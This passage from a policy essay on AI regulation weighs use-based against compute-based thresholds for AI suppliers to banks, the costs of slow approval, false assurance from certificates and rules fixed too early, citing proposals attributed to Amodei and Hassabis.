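Rules meant to reduce dependence could increase it by driving out small suppliers, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on them, as in the nuclear industry. Stoica warns against burdens that favour established companies over start-ups and open-source developers. When Amodei published the proposal for an FAA-style regime, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

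Both Amodei and Hassabis would exempt smaller developers. Amodei would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power. Hassabis would base thresholds on performance tests, so less advanced models from start-ups and universities would not need a review.

These exemptions suit rules on dangerous abilities, but they could miss a critical supplier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that thresholds based on computing power may overlook small AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people use. For example, a small, cheap fraud model could screen payments for nine in ten banks.

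A threshold based on use works better for dependence, as in the EU and UK regimes for critical suppliers. A start-up with one small bank as a client would have no extra duties. The duties would begin when many important services relied on it, when it should have more revenue to pay for them. Regulators would need to phase the duties in, because a supplier might otherwise turn away the client that would push it past the threshold.

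Duties on customers can also help or hurt small suppliers. If banks must collect a lot of evidence about every model, they may choose the supplier with the largest compliance department. A rule that banks must have a tested alternative would give smaller suppliers a market, although many banks might choose another large company as their alternative.

### Slow approval, false assurance and rules fixed too early

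Approval can take so long that customers miss useful improvements. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through US or European regulation. Aviation standards pose a related problem, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), because they require document checks at each stage of development, while AI developers repeatedly revise their models as they get new data.

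Hassabis proposes a much faster review, of up to 30 days before release. If a company releases a new model every six weeks, its customers would get each one up to a month late. That seems tolerable for a new model but not for an urgent security fix, and Hassabis does not say how big an update must be to need a review. Continuity rules can avoid most of this delay. A regulator could let suppliers release new versions without a prior review but make them keep the old one available for a few months, so that critical users can test the new version before they switch.

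A certificate may also persuade customers to stop checking. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a one-off certificate fails for systems that keep changing, and compares companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar criticism of FINRA. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved a new warning label for high-risk firms, but FINRA gave the label to none in the first year. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral either.

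The usual reply is to make the checks more independent, which should help but may not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations wants the writing of safety standards to be funded from outside the industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also favours independent standards and audits, rather than a regulator under White House control. But French nuclear inspectors were independent of Creusot Forge and still missed its false records for years.

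Repeated tests by customers would be a useful second check. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) suggests that banks could share some evidence about a model's general weaknesses to avoid repeating the same work. But it notes that shared models can give different results at banks with different data, and that relying on a few of them could spread their weaknesses.

The last objection is that regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a regulatory plan from OpenAI depended on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly did not exist yet. Amodei writes that Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules because detailed laws in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks. Hassabis's answer is to update the tests regularly, perhaps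 every quarter, which works better for tests than for laws.

Waiting also carries a risk, described by the Collingridge dilemma, that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too widespread to change easily. This applies strongly to dependence on suppliers, because each year that a bank relies on one model, it may lose more of the staff who could do the work without it. Registers and notice periods are cheap to introduce and easy to drop if they prove useless. Limits on how many banks may use one model are much harder to undo, because a bank that has rebuilt its systems around another model would have to pay to change back.
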